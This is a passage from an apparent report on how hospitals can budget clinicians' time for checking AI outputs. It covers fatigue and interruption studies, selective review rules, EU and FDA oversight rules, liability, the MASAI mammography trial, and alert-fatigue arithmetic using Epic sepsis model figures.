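By contrast, the three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* found no effect on how well doctors diagnosed. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, reviewed 19 studies and found only one that directly examined task errors. They conclude that nobody has shown a causal link to patient harm and note that some interruptions bring information that staff need. In the intensive care study, physicians' certainty about a test case was 0.29 points lower on a five-point scale for every ten extra interruptions in a shift. The test cases had no correct answer, so the less certain physicians may have decided just as well.

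Checking a draft means comparing doses, dates and results one by one, which is probably more like prescribing than diagnosis. That is a reason to protect review from avoidable interruptions, but a nurse who is worried about a patient should still be able to reach the reviewer.

Clinicians who work nights or many shifts in a row may have enough time for review but use it less well because they are tired. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan provide data on 129,228 emergency visits to one academic centre between 2010 and 2012 in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (2025). In *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), they trained a model to recognise notes by doctors who had worked at least five of the previous seven days. The model also flagged notes from overnight shifts and from periods with many patients. Doctors' tests for heart attack were 19% less likely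 to find one for each standard deviation increase in predicted fatigue. This links predicted fatigue to worse decisions but does not show that fatigue caused them.

Smaller studies have tested clinicians before and after work. *Impact of Shift Work and Long Working Hours on Worker Cognitive Functions* reports that 13 emergency physicians recalled about 31 words on a memory test before a shift, 29 after a day shift and 27 after a night shift, though two other tests showed no change. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures before and after a day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

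Reading a record can be tiring. In a simulation reported in *Association of Electronic Health Record Use With Physician Fatigue and Efficiency*, 4 of 25 physicians showed physical signs of fatigue while looking up a patient's last weight, but 15 did while working out whether a laboratory value was false. The second task is similar to reviewing AI output in a hospital.

*Shift Happens* cautions that research has not yet shown that physicians' fatigue harms patients. One possible reason is that tired doctors compensate by double-checking their work or asking a colleague to check it. If so, they keep patients safe by taking extra time, which they won't have if the attention budget leaves no slack at night.

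Doctors may also skip slower steps as their list of patients grows. Martini, Monas and Hodgson (2026), in *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department*, studied 287,925 emergency visits in Arizona. After adjustment for differences between patients, 21.8% of physicians' first patients of the day had a CT scan with contrast dye, compared with 19.6% of their 17th patients. The rate of scans without contrast, which take less preparation, didn't change. The effect is small, and most earlier studies found that imaging rises when departments are busy. The study also measured each patient's place in the doctor's daily sequence, not how many patients the doctor was treating at once. The result is at best a hint that a time-consuming check of an AI output would be among the first tasks doctors skip.

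### Use of an AI tool over a shift

A trial of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models, offers more direct evidence of how clinicians' use of AI changes during a shift. The study appeared in Nature Medicine, and *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports its results. It covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one with the tool and one without. Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks. The odds of a doctor opening it also fell by 28% with each further hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

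For example, suppose a doctor opens the tool for half of her patients at the start of a shift, so the odds are 1. An hour later the odds are 0.72, and she opens it for 42% of patients. If the hourly ratio stays the same, the odds after four hours are 0.72⁴, or 0.27, and she opens it for 21%.

The declines in use over the month and within each shift may have different causes. Novelty can wear off over four weeks, while doctors may tire during a shift and may also have more patients waiting. Yesil blames fatigue, but the figures on use can't separate it from lack of time. Poor output is a less likely explanation, since expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. The tool didn't measurably save time, since patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Doctors were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, so they seem to have saved it for cases where they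 thought it would help.

The trial measured voluntary use of SHAKED, not how well doctors reviewed its output. Doctors who didn't open it had no AI output to check, and their patients still received ordinary care. Where a hospital requires sign-off, doctors will open nearly every draft, no matter how tired they are. If they become less willing to spend time on AI, as doctors did in the trial, they may sign more quickly, and counting opened drafts would not reveal this.

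### From observations to a budget

An attention budget should start from the hardest shift that recurs often enough to plan for, such as a weekend night or the Monday after a holiday weekend. A nurse with 90 spare minutes on a quiet afternoon and 30 on a busy night can't use the afternoon's spare minutes for the night's patients. Hospitals can use logs to identify the heaviest shifts with little effort, and observers can then follow clinicians on those shifts, including the nights that both 2026 observation studies left out.

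To estimate the time available for review, the hospital subtracts direct care, other required work, breaks, and a reserve for emergencies from the length of the shift. Without the reserve, a single cardiac arrest can use up the review time. The hospital can use records of past shifts to set the reserve, for example at the number of minutes that emergencies exceeded on only one shift in ten.

The invented hospital sends its deterioration alerts to a response nurse, with one nurse on each of three eight-hour shifts. Ten ward physicians review discharge summaries and blood-test orders on the day shift. The hospital observes its worst regular shifts to get these illustrative figures.

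| Minutes per shift (illustrative) | Response nurse | Ward physician |
|---|---|---|
| Length of shift | 480 | 600 |
| Direct care and other existing work | 300 | 480 |
| Breaks | 30 | 30 |
| Reserve for emergencies | 90 | 60 |
| Left for AI review | 60 | 30 |

When the hospital added up the physicians' existing work, it left out writing discharge summaries and placing routine blood-test orders, because the AI systems now do both. Otherwise, it would have counted time for writing a summary as well as time for checking the draft that replaced it.

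The minutes in the last row count only if they are protected, meaning that the rota assigns them to review and a colleague takes the reviewer's phone and other calls. The intensive care physicians in Germany took an average of 78 minutes of breaks in a 12-hour shift, but this time would not count as protected because they stayed on the unit throughout and kept answering calls and nurses' questions. If only five of the ten ward physicians had a colleague to cover them, the hospital should count 150 minutes instead of 300.

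With cover for everyone, the response nurses have 3 × 60 = 180 minutes a day for alerts, and the physicians have 10 × 30 = 300 minutes for summaries and orders.

### Comparing the budget with the load

An average day brings 45.6 alerts. At ten minutes each, reviewing them properly would take 456 minutes, about two and a half times the 180 minutes the response nurses have available. They can properly review 18. The other 27 or 28 get a hurried look or none, or take time from the reserve and from other patients. If returning to an interrupted task adds two minutes per alert, the nurses can properly review only 15.

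Reviewing summaries and orders takes 240 + 120 = 360 minutes, but physicians have only 300. The shortfall averages six minutes per doctor, but the work isn't divided evenly. A doctor with an average share has 6 summaries and 12 orders, which take 36 minutes to review. A doctor who is discharging ten patients has 52 minutes of review and the same 30 minutes to do it in. When one of the ten doctors is off sick, the available time falls to 270 minutes while the load stays at 360.

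The hospital should keep the two comparisons separate, because a doctor has to sign the discharge summaries and can't hand them to the response nurse. A manager can also count unanswered alerts, but the physicians' shortfall could go unnoticed. They could make up the missing hour by spending three minutes on each summary instead of four, and the record would still show 60 signed summaries.

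## Decide which outputs a clinician must check one by one

The ward physicians at the invented hospital have 300 minutes a day to do 360 minutes of review, so some outputs will not get a full individual check unless the hospital adds staff or uses less AI. If managers don't choose which outputs those are, tired doctors will end up choosing by skimming.

### The choices, and how to choose

In the strictest arrangement, individual checking, a clinician examines every output before anyone acts on it. Under selective review, a clinician individually checks only the riskiest or most uncertain outputs and a random sample of the rest. With later sampling, every output takes effect and someone checks a few afterwards, as hospitals do with the Oxipit chest X-ray product. A hospital can also skip routine review and rely on staff to report problems, which may be enough for a tool that suggests appointment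 times.

The choice depends first on severity, meaning the worst harm that a wrong output could plausibly cause. An unneeded blood test means a needle stick and the loss of a little blood, while a discharge summary that leaves out a blood thinner can lead to a stroke.

Reversibility matters as much, and agents make it harder to judge because their actions change things outside the software. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of AI agents on non-clinical tasks. Restoring the agent's state to before the error would have been enough in only 35 of them. An AI model did the tracing, so the count is approximate, but the same problem would arise in a hospital, where resetting an agent doesn't recall a blood sample or cancel an order that the laboratory has already received.

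The hospital also has to compare how soon an error could cause harm with how soon a clinician could check the output. If an agent orders tests in the evening for the morning blood round, a doctor has all night to cancel them. But when an agent changes the rate of an infusion, the patient gets the new dose within seconds, and a check the next day can protect only later patients.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to see the error. A doctor who knows the patient can usually tell whether a kidney test makes sense, but not whether a risk score of 0.31 should have been 0.24. Asking her to approve each score therefore takes time and catches almost no errors. Someone can find those errors by comparing many scores with what happened to the patients. An agent's error can also be hidden in an earlier step. Wang and colleagues found that the typical error entered about a fifth of the way through a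 run, so a reviewer who sees only the final order may see nothing wrong with it.

Individual checks are most useful when an error could quickly cause severe harm that is hard to undo, and when the reviewer can see the error. If the harm would be severe but the reviewer cannot see the error, a clinician's sign-off gives little protection, and the hospital needs another safeguard or should not use the tool for that task.

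| Output (illustrative) | Worst likely harm | Can staff undo it? | Time before harm | Can a reviewer see the error? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alert | Unneeded treatment | Until treatment starts | Minutes to hours | Usually, at the bedside | Check every alert |
| Discharge summary | Wrong medicines at home | Hard once the patient has left | Hours to days | Only against the record | Check every summary |
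| Blood-test order with a risk flag | Wrong treatment based on the wrong test | Until staff take the blood | Hours | Usually | Check every order |
| Other blood-test order | An unneeded test | Until staff take the blood | Hours | Usually | Check a random sample |

The discharge summaries stay in the strictest group even though they take up most of the ward physicians' review time. The Dutch study of AI-written summaries suggests that a hospital has no obvious way to pick out the doubtful ones without reading them all. The alerts stay there too, because a nurse has to act on each one, and the hospital can cut that work only by sending fewer alerts.

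### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between suppliers and users. Article 14(1), reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 4, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, watch for malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

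Article 26 requires the hospital, as the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. These people must also have the "necessary support". A lawyer could argue that support includes time, but the article doesn't mention minutes or staffing. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. These include many AI medical devices, but may not include a tool that only drafts summaries.

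Hospitals have longer to prepare than the Act first allowed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the later date for AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the FDA's guidance on decision support mainly addresses whether software counts as a medical device. Software for clinicians can be exempt if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. For this review, the product should give clinicians "patient-specific information", according to the guidance as quoted in The Regulatory Review. FDA guidance has excluded software for time-critical decisions from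 this exemption because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to manage an independent review. A deterioration alert may well be time-critical. If so, its maker has to meet the FDA's rules for devices, but meeting them doesn't give the response nurse more time to check the alert.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, jointly published voluntary guidance in September 2025. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, staff training, quality monitoring after a tool goes into use, and confidential reporting of safety events.

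None of these texts sets a minimum time per review or a maximum load per reviewer. The AI Act comes closest in its rule on biometric identification, which requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a private commentary, this is the only place where the Act sets a number of people. A hospital could therefore name a trained doctor with full authority to override, give her 12 seconds per order, and break no numerical limit. It would still have trouble showing that her oversight was effective, which is the word Article 14 uses. An attention budget gives the hospital figures it can defend to an inspector or a court.

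### Liability without time

Suppose a ward physician signs ten AI-drafted summaries in half an hour. One leaves out a blood thinner, and the patient has a stroke at home. The physician's signature shows that she accepted the summary. The supplier's instructions require users to verify every draft, and the hospital's policy names her as the reviewer. The drug was in the medication chart, so an expert witness can say that a careful doctor would have found it. The record doesn't show that she had only three minutes for a check that takes four.

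Courts in many countries ask what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the circumstances, including any shortage of time. A shortage may also shift some of the liability to the hospital, as the doctor's employer or as the body that set her workload. But it is a weak defence if nobody recorded it, and the other side can reply that she should have refused to sign. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if harm occurs and someone questions compliance, it will matter how far the person overseeing the AI followed the supplier's instructions. So instructions that no one could follow in the time available protect the supplier more than the doctor.

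Gaube and colleagues describe oversight that gives people responsibility "but not the agency, to prevent harm". Price argues that the idea that physicians hold final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works. The law does not yet address either criticism. In *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) say that research has not sufficiently addressed the practical question of how liability is divided when clinicians override AI. A doctor therefore can't protect herself from liability by always overriding the tool or always accepting its output.

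The hospital can reduce this unfairness with ordinary records. The rota should show the minutes set aside for review. The software should let a doctor mark an output as "not reviewed" and pass it on, so that signing isn't the only way to clear the queue. If the hospital decides that some outputs need no individual check, a named committee should approve that in writing, so that the decision belongs to the hospital and no doctor's name goes on an order she never saw. Local law may also limit which orders can go ahead without a clinician's signature. Many hospitals already let nurses order certain tests under physician-approved standing protocols, and an agent's orders would need at least as clear a basis.

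### Sending the uncertain cases to a person

Selective review often relies on the AI system to report how sure it is. The hospital sets a confidence threshold. Outputs above it go ahead, and those below it go to a clinician. The share of outputs that end up correct is:

final accuracy = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted outputs) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

For example, if the system accepts 70% of outputs without review and 84% of those are correct, and 90% of the remaining 30% are correct after review, final accuracy is 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 86%. The gain depends on whether the outputs the system is least confident about are the ones it got wrong.

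*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this can vary between systems. The team, mostly at the company Scale AI, tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent, with a target of 76% correct after review, and tested the threshold on the other half.

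GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the target, however, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. For 120 outputs a day, that is 47 reviews against about 36. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. Given one of each, it assigned higher confidence to the correct answer about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% by chance. Across all 16 agents, this ability to rank answers was essentially unrelated to accuracy. A hospital that compares products on accuracy alone therefore learns little about how much review each will need.

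The exact percentages are less reliable than they look. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 also had equal accuracy, and Qwen ranked its answers better, yet Qwen needed human review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. None of Qwen's usable thresholds fell close to the target, so it overshot. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and the researchers could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

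No clinician reviewed any cases in the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the cases sent to a person would end up correct. They calculated that this figure could fall to about 68% before Sonnet 5 missed the target, but only to about 81% before GPT-5.4 did. A hospital whose reviewers are tired or rushed could therefore lose the benefit of selective review, and would lose it sooner with an agent that ranks its answers badly. The target was also low. When it was raised to 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of its cases, so selective review saved them little work.

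### When the system is sure and wrong

A wrong output with high confidence passes the threshold, and no clinician sees it. The study's figures imply that about 16% of the Sonnet 5 answers that went ahead without review were wrong. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports a similar result from a retrospective test. Its system sent 27.7% of cases to review. Accuracy was 71.5% across all cases and 84.4% among those not sent to review, but about 564 of the roughly 1,425 wrong outputs were in that unreviewed group.

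Some systems' confidence scores show very little doubt. In the READY study, Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that such models are quickly becoming more accurate, but their confidence still doesn't reflect their limits.

Specialised imaging systems can do better if they measure uncertainty separately from the finding itself. *AI-guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* describes a strategy that left confident cases to the AI and sent uncertain ones to radiologists. Among the confident cases, the AI would have missed only one of the cancers found at screening. When the researchers ignored uncertainty and used only the AI's cancer score to choose cases for double reading, radiologists had to review 91.1% of examinations to get similar results. *Building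 Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a related approach from Mass General Brigham. Researchers there set reliability targets in advance for ruling a condition in or out, and cases that meet neither target fall into a "Gray Zone" for human review.

Earlier estimates of large reductions in clinicians' workload came mostly from simulations. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that in simulations on historical data, CoDoC, a system that learns when to defer to a clinician, cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. No clinician had to handle the remaining cases in these simulations.

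A referral can affect the clinician's judgement. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 259 clinicians to work on cases of acute respiratory failure with an AI that either always gave its prediction or withheld inaccurate ones. Treatment accuracy was 55% when clinicians saw the inaccurate predictions and 62% when the system withheld them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But clinicians who got no prediction were more likely to leave out a treatment the patient needed, though only if they had not used AI in practice before. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A referral should therefore include a note that the system could not make a reliable prediction and that the patient still needs a full assessment.

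To catch errors the system makes with high confidence, the hospital needs checks that don't depend on that confidence. It can send high-consequence outputs to a person regardless of confidence, and check a random sample of the outputs that went ahead without review.

### MASAI, the largest trial of moving readers

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that breast screening and colonoscopy offer the strongest evidence that AI helps with perceptual tasks. Much of the breast screening evidence comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

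Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on those scored 8 or higher. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI decided only which ones needed a second reader.

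*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that randomised 105,934 women. There were 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, and the rate of false alarms was about the same.

Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those that appear between screening rounds or within two years of a clear result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final analysis, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading.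 The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for fewer readings, and the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. The trial thus showed that the AI arrangement was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

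This is good evidence that a hospital can take some readers away from low-risk work without harming patients, but the conditions were favourable. All reading took place at one centre, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. They had both the risk scores and the AI's marks, so the trial can't separate the effect of reassigning readers from the effect of helping them read the images. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

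The interim figures show why a hospital might want to go further and leave low-scoring mammograms unread. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one per 5,000 examinations. Skipping those mammograms would have removed about two thirds of the readings in the AI group and missed six of its 244 cancers. The trial didn't test this, so its safety results don't extend to outputs that nobody looks at.

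### The blood-test orders

No one has tested selective review of blood-test orders on anything like that scale, so the invented hospital has to rely on its own reasoning and data. It writes a rule that flags an order if the result will decide a drug dose, if the patient is severely anaemic, if the agent has replaced a test that a doctor planned, or if the agent reports low confidence. The first three triggers work even when the agent reports high confidence. The rule flags 30 of the 120 daily orders, and a doctor checks each of them before staff take the blood. A computer picks about five of the other 90 at random for the same check.

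| Ward review, minutes a day (illustrative) | Every order checked | Selective review |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 240 | 240 |
| Flagged orders | 30 | 30 |
| Other orders | 90 | 5 |
| Total | 360 | 275 |
| Minutes available | 300 | 300 |

The review now fits, with 25 minutes to spare across ten doctors, but the ward would be short again if one doctor were off sick. The plan also fails if checking a summary takes more than about 4.4 minutes, and the Kyoto trial suggested 6.4. A doctor who discharges ten patients still has 40 minutes of summaries to check in her 30 minutes, so the ward needs a way to share them out.

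On an average day, 85 orders go ahead unchecked. Suppose 2% of the unflagged orders are wrong, which is 1.8 a day. The sample will include one of these about once every ten days. The other 1.7 a day, or about 620 a year, will reach patients unchecked. Most would mean an unneeded test, or a missing result that delays a decision until the next blood round. If the rule fails to flag a dangerous kind of order, some could do much more harm.

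Checking every order would not have stopped all of these errors either. If doctors caught 39% of them, as in the hospital's earlier example, they would stop about 0.7 a day. Selective review therefore lets through roughly 240 more wrong orders a year than full review would. In return, doctors no longer have to take time from checking discharge summaries, where an error can do far more harm. The committee that approves the change should see both numbers.

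The sample is mainly useful for testing the 2% assumption, but this takes time. Five orders a day make 150 in a month. If a month's sample contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 2%, by the usual 95% standard, because at that rate about one in 20 samples of 150 would contain no errors. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the errors they look at and find none, the true rate could be as high as 3.3%. Reviewers should therefore check sampled orders more slowly and carefully than the rest.

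A sudden change is easier to spot. If a software update raised the error rate from 2% to 10%, a week's sample of 35 orders would contain three or four errors on average instead of fewer than one. The hospital can review a larger sample in the first weeks after an update, and it should decide beforehand what result would end the agent's permission to place orders without review.

A doctor can't find tests that the agent should have ordered but didn't by checking a sample of its orders. To look for missing tests, she has to start from a patient's record. She could pick one or two patients a day at random, read their records and ask which tests are missing. At five minutes each, two patients would use 10 of the 25 spare minutes.

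## Set a limit on the number of alerts

On an average day, the invented hospital's software sends 45.6 deterioration alerts, and the response nurses can properly review 18 of them in the 180 minutes their rota allows. The hospital can add nurses or send fewer alerts. Sending fewer would drop some alerts about patients who really are getting worse, but nurses who get too many alerts also miss patients. The hospital can estimate which loss is larger.

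### How clinicians respond to more alerts

Alert fatigue means clinicians respond less to alerts because they get so many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations. The first is overload, in which a clinician gets so many alerts, most of them useless, that she lacks the time and attention to pick out the useful ones. The second is desensitisation, in which she stops noticing an alert because she has seen it so often. Hospitals need to cut useless alerts to relieve overload, but changing how an alert looks might get a desensitised clinician to respond to it again.

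The study covered 112 primary care clinicians at health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug warnings repeated one she had already received about the same patient that year.

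The results mostly fitted the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients they saw in a year made no difference. To test desensitisation, the researchers tracked acceptance of six new reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, and patients who came later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

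If the 30% drop holds for each additional reminder, a fourth reminder per visit would reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose they accept 30% of reminders when they get one per visit. They would then accept 21% at two per visit, 14.7% at three and 10.3% at four. Over 100 visits, they would accept 30 reminders at one per visit, 42 at two, 44 at three and 41 at four. The median clinician in the study got 3.2 reminders per visit.

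But the study compared different clinicians rather than removing reminders and watching what the same clinicians did next, so the 30% may partly reflect differences in their patients. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit well with overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a factor they couldn't measure, such as patients taking many medicines, explains this result.

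Evidence from a 2,000-bed hospital in Seoul fits desensitisation better. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied 2.7 million drug alerts to 993 doctors over 18 months. Doctors began to override a larger share of alerts after the first year, and the increase was greater among doctors who got more alerts. The number of alerts rose at about the same time, so overload could also explain the change. Six reminders in New York are too few to rule out desensitisation, and a hospital should plan for both desensitisation and overload.

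### Why a high override rate proves little

Earlier research that Ancker and colleagues cite found that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many alerts deserve to be overridden, and a wide-awake doctor would dismiss them too, so these figures don't prove fatigue, although hospitals often think they do. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* (Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital in Jeddah where the software treated the saline in a drug infusion as part of an allergy and sent needless warnings when doctors ordered another drug in saline.

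The review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care doctors override about 90% of interaction alerts and that 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. So for every 100 alerts, doctors rightly override about 76, wrongly override 14 and accept 10. If all 10 acceptances were right, 24 alerts deserved a response and doctors missed 14 of them, which is more than half. The 90% override rate doesn't show this, and it also makes doctors' decisions look worse overall than they are.

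The rate also depends on who gets the alert. In the New York clinics, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, but nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept one. The researchers didn't check which responses were right, so the nurse practitioners may have been more careful or just more willing to follow the software.

How clinicians handle alerts is better evidence of fatigue. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. Interruptive alerts stop a clinician's current task until she responds. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system that sent its inpatient staff 53,106 of these each month. Staff spent about 71 hours a month on them, or less than five seconds each, which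 is too little time to open a chart. To find out how many overrides are mistakes, a hospital needs someone to check a sample of them against the patients' records.

### From patients to alerts

For a deterioration alert, the number of useless messages is largely predictable before anyone switches the software on. It depends on the number of patients, on prevalence (the share who have the condition), on sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software flags) and on specificity (the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone):

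true alerts = patients × prevalence × sensitivity

false alerts = patients × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern a patient who has the condition. Dividing 1 by it gives the number of alerts staff must review to find one true case.

The invented hospital has 400 inpatients, and eight of them (2%) deteriorate on an average day. Its software has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so it sends 6.4 true alerts (400 × 0.02 × 0.80) and 39.2 false ones (400 × 0.98 × 0.10) a day, or 45.6 in all. The positive predictive value is 14%, which means nurses review about seven alerts for each true case.

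Stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 49 to 1, so even a product that flags only a tenth of the stable patients will produce far more false alerts than true ones. For the same reason, a small gain in specificity saves clinicians a lot of work. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.97 would cut false alerts from 39.2 to 11.8.

### The Epic sepsis model

We can check these formulas against a model from Epic that hundreds of US hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model sent alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so it caught 843. That gives a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive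 predictive value of 12%.

Even that 12% overstates what the alerts added. Of the 843 patients, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway, so the alerts might have speeded up treatment for only the other 183. The hospital would have had to follow up alerts in 38 hospitalisations to find one such patient.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A supplier and a hospital can therefore report different accuracy figures because they count different patients as sick.

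Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it. The second version outperformed the first at all four. At a sensitivity of 60%, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. By Epic's count in August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the second.

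The second version still produces many false alerts. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. The number falls to between four and eight if the hospital counts sepsis that develops at any point in the stay.

The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap at three hospitals near Boston that had not tuned the model. When the researchers counted each hospitalisation once, 14.5% of those with an alert were true cases. When they judged the model's predictions hour by hour, only about 4% of the positive ones were followed by sepsis within eight hours, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses get alerts one at a time, so a hospital that uses the 14.5% figure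 to plan their workload could badly underestimate it.

Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's thresholds. To reach 60% sensitivity, one of the four health systems had to send an alert at a score of 14, while another could wait until 37. Specificity at those settings ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study in which the model's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

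### Eighteen reviews a day

The hypothetical hospital could raise its alert threshold until sensitivity falls to 0.60 and specificity rises to 0.97. The software would then send 16.6 alerts a day, 4.8 true and 11.8 false, and the nurses could review every one.

| Per day (illustrative) | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.97 |
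| Alerts | 45.6 | 16.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 29% |
| Alerts the nurses review | 18 | 16.6 |
| True cases found, reviewing at random | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| True cases found, reviewing the highest risk first | 4.9 | 4.8 |

With the lower threshold, nurses who pick 18 alerts at random find about 2.5 of the day's eight cases (18 × 0.14). With the higher threshold they find 4.8, nearly twice as many. Although the higher threshold is less sensitive, nurses find more patients because a smaller share of the alerts they review is false.

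This comparison assumes that each patient triggers at most one alert a day, every review takes ten minutes, a nurse who reviews a true alert always recognises the problem, and an alert nobody reviews does no good. If nurses recognised only 60% of the true cases they reviewed, both results would shrink by the same proportion and the higher threshold would still do better.

The last row of the table shows that the lower threshold does as well as the higher one if the nurses always take the patient with the highest score. The 16.6 highest-scoring alerts are the ones the higher threshold would have sent, and they contain 4.8 true cases. The nurses then have time for one or two more reviews, which add about 0.1 true cases. The gain therefore comes from using the 18 reviews on the highest-scoring patients, and raising the threshold is one way to do that.

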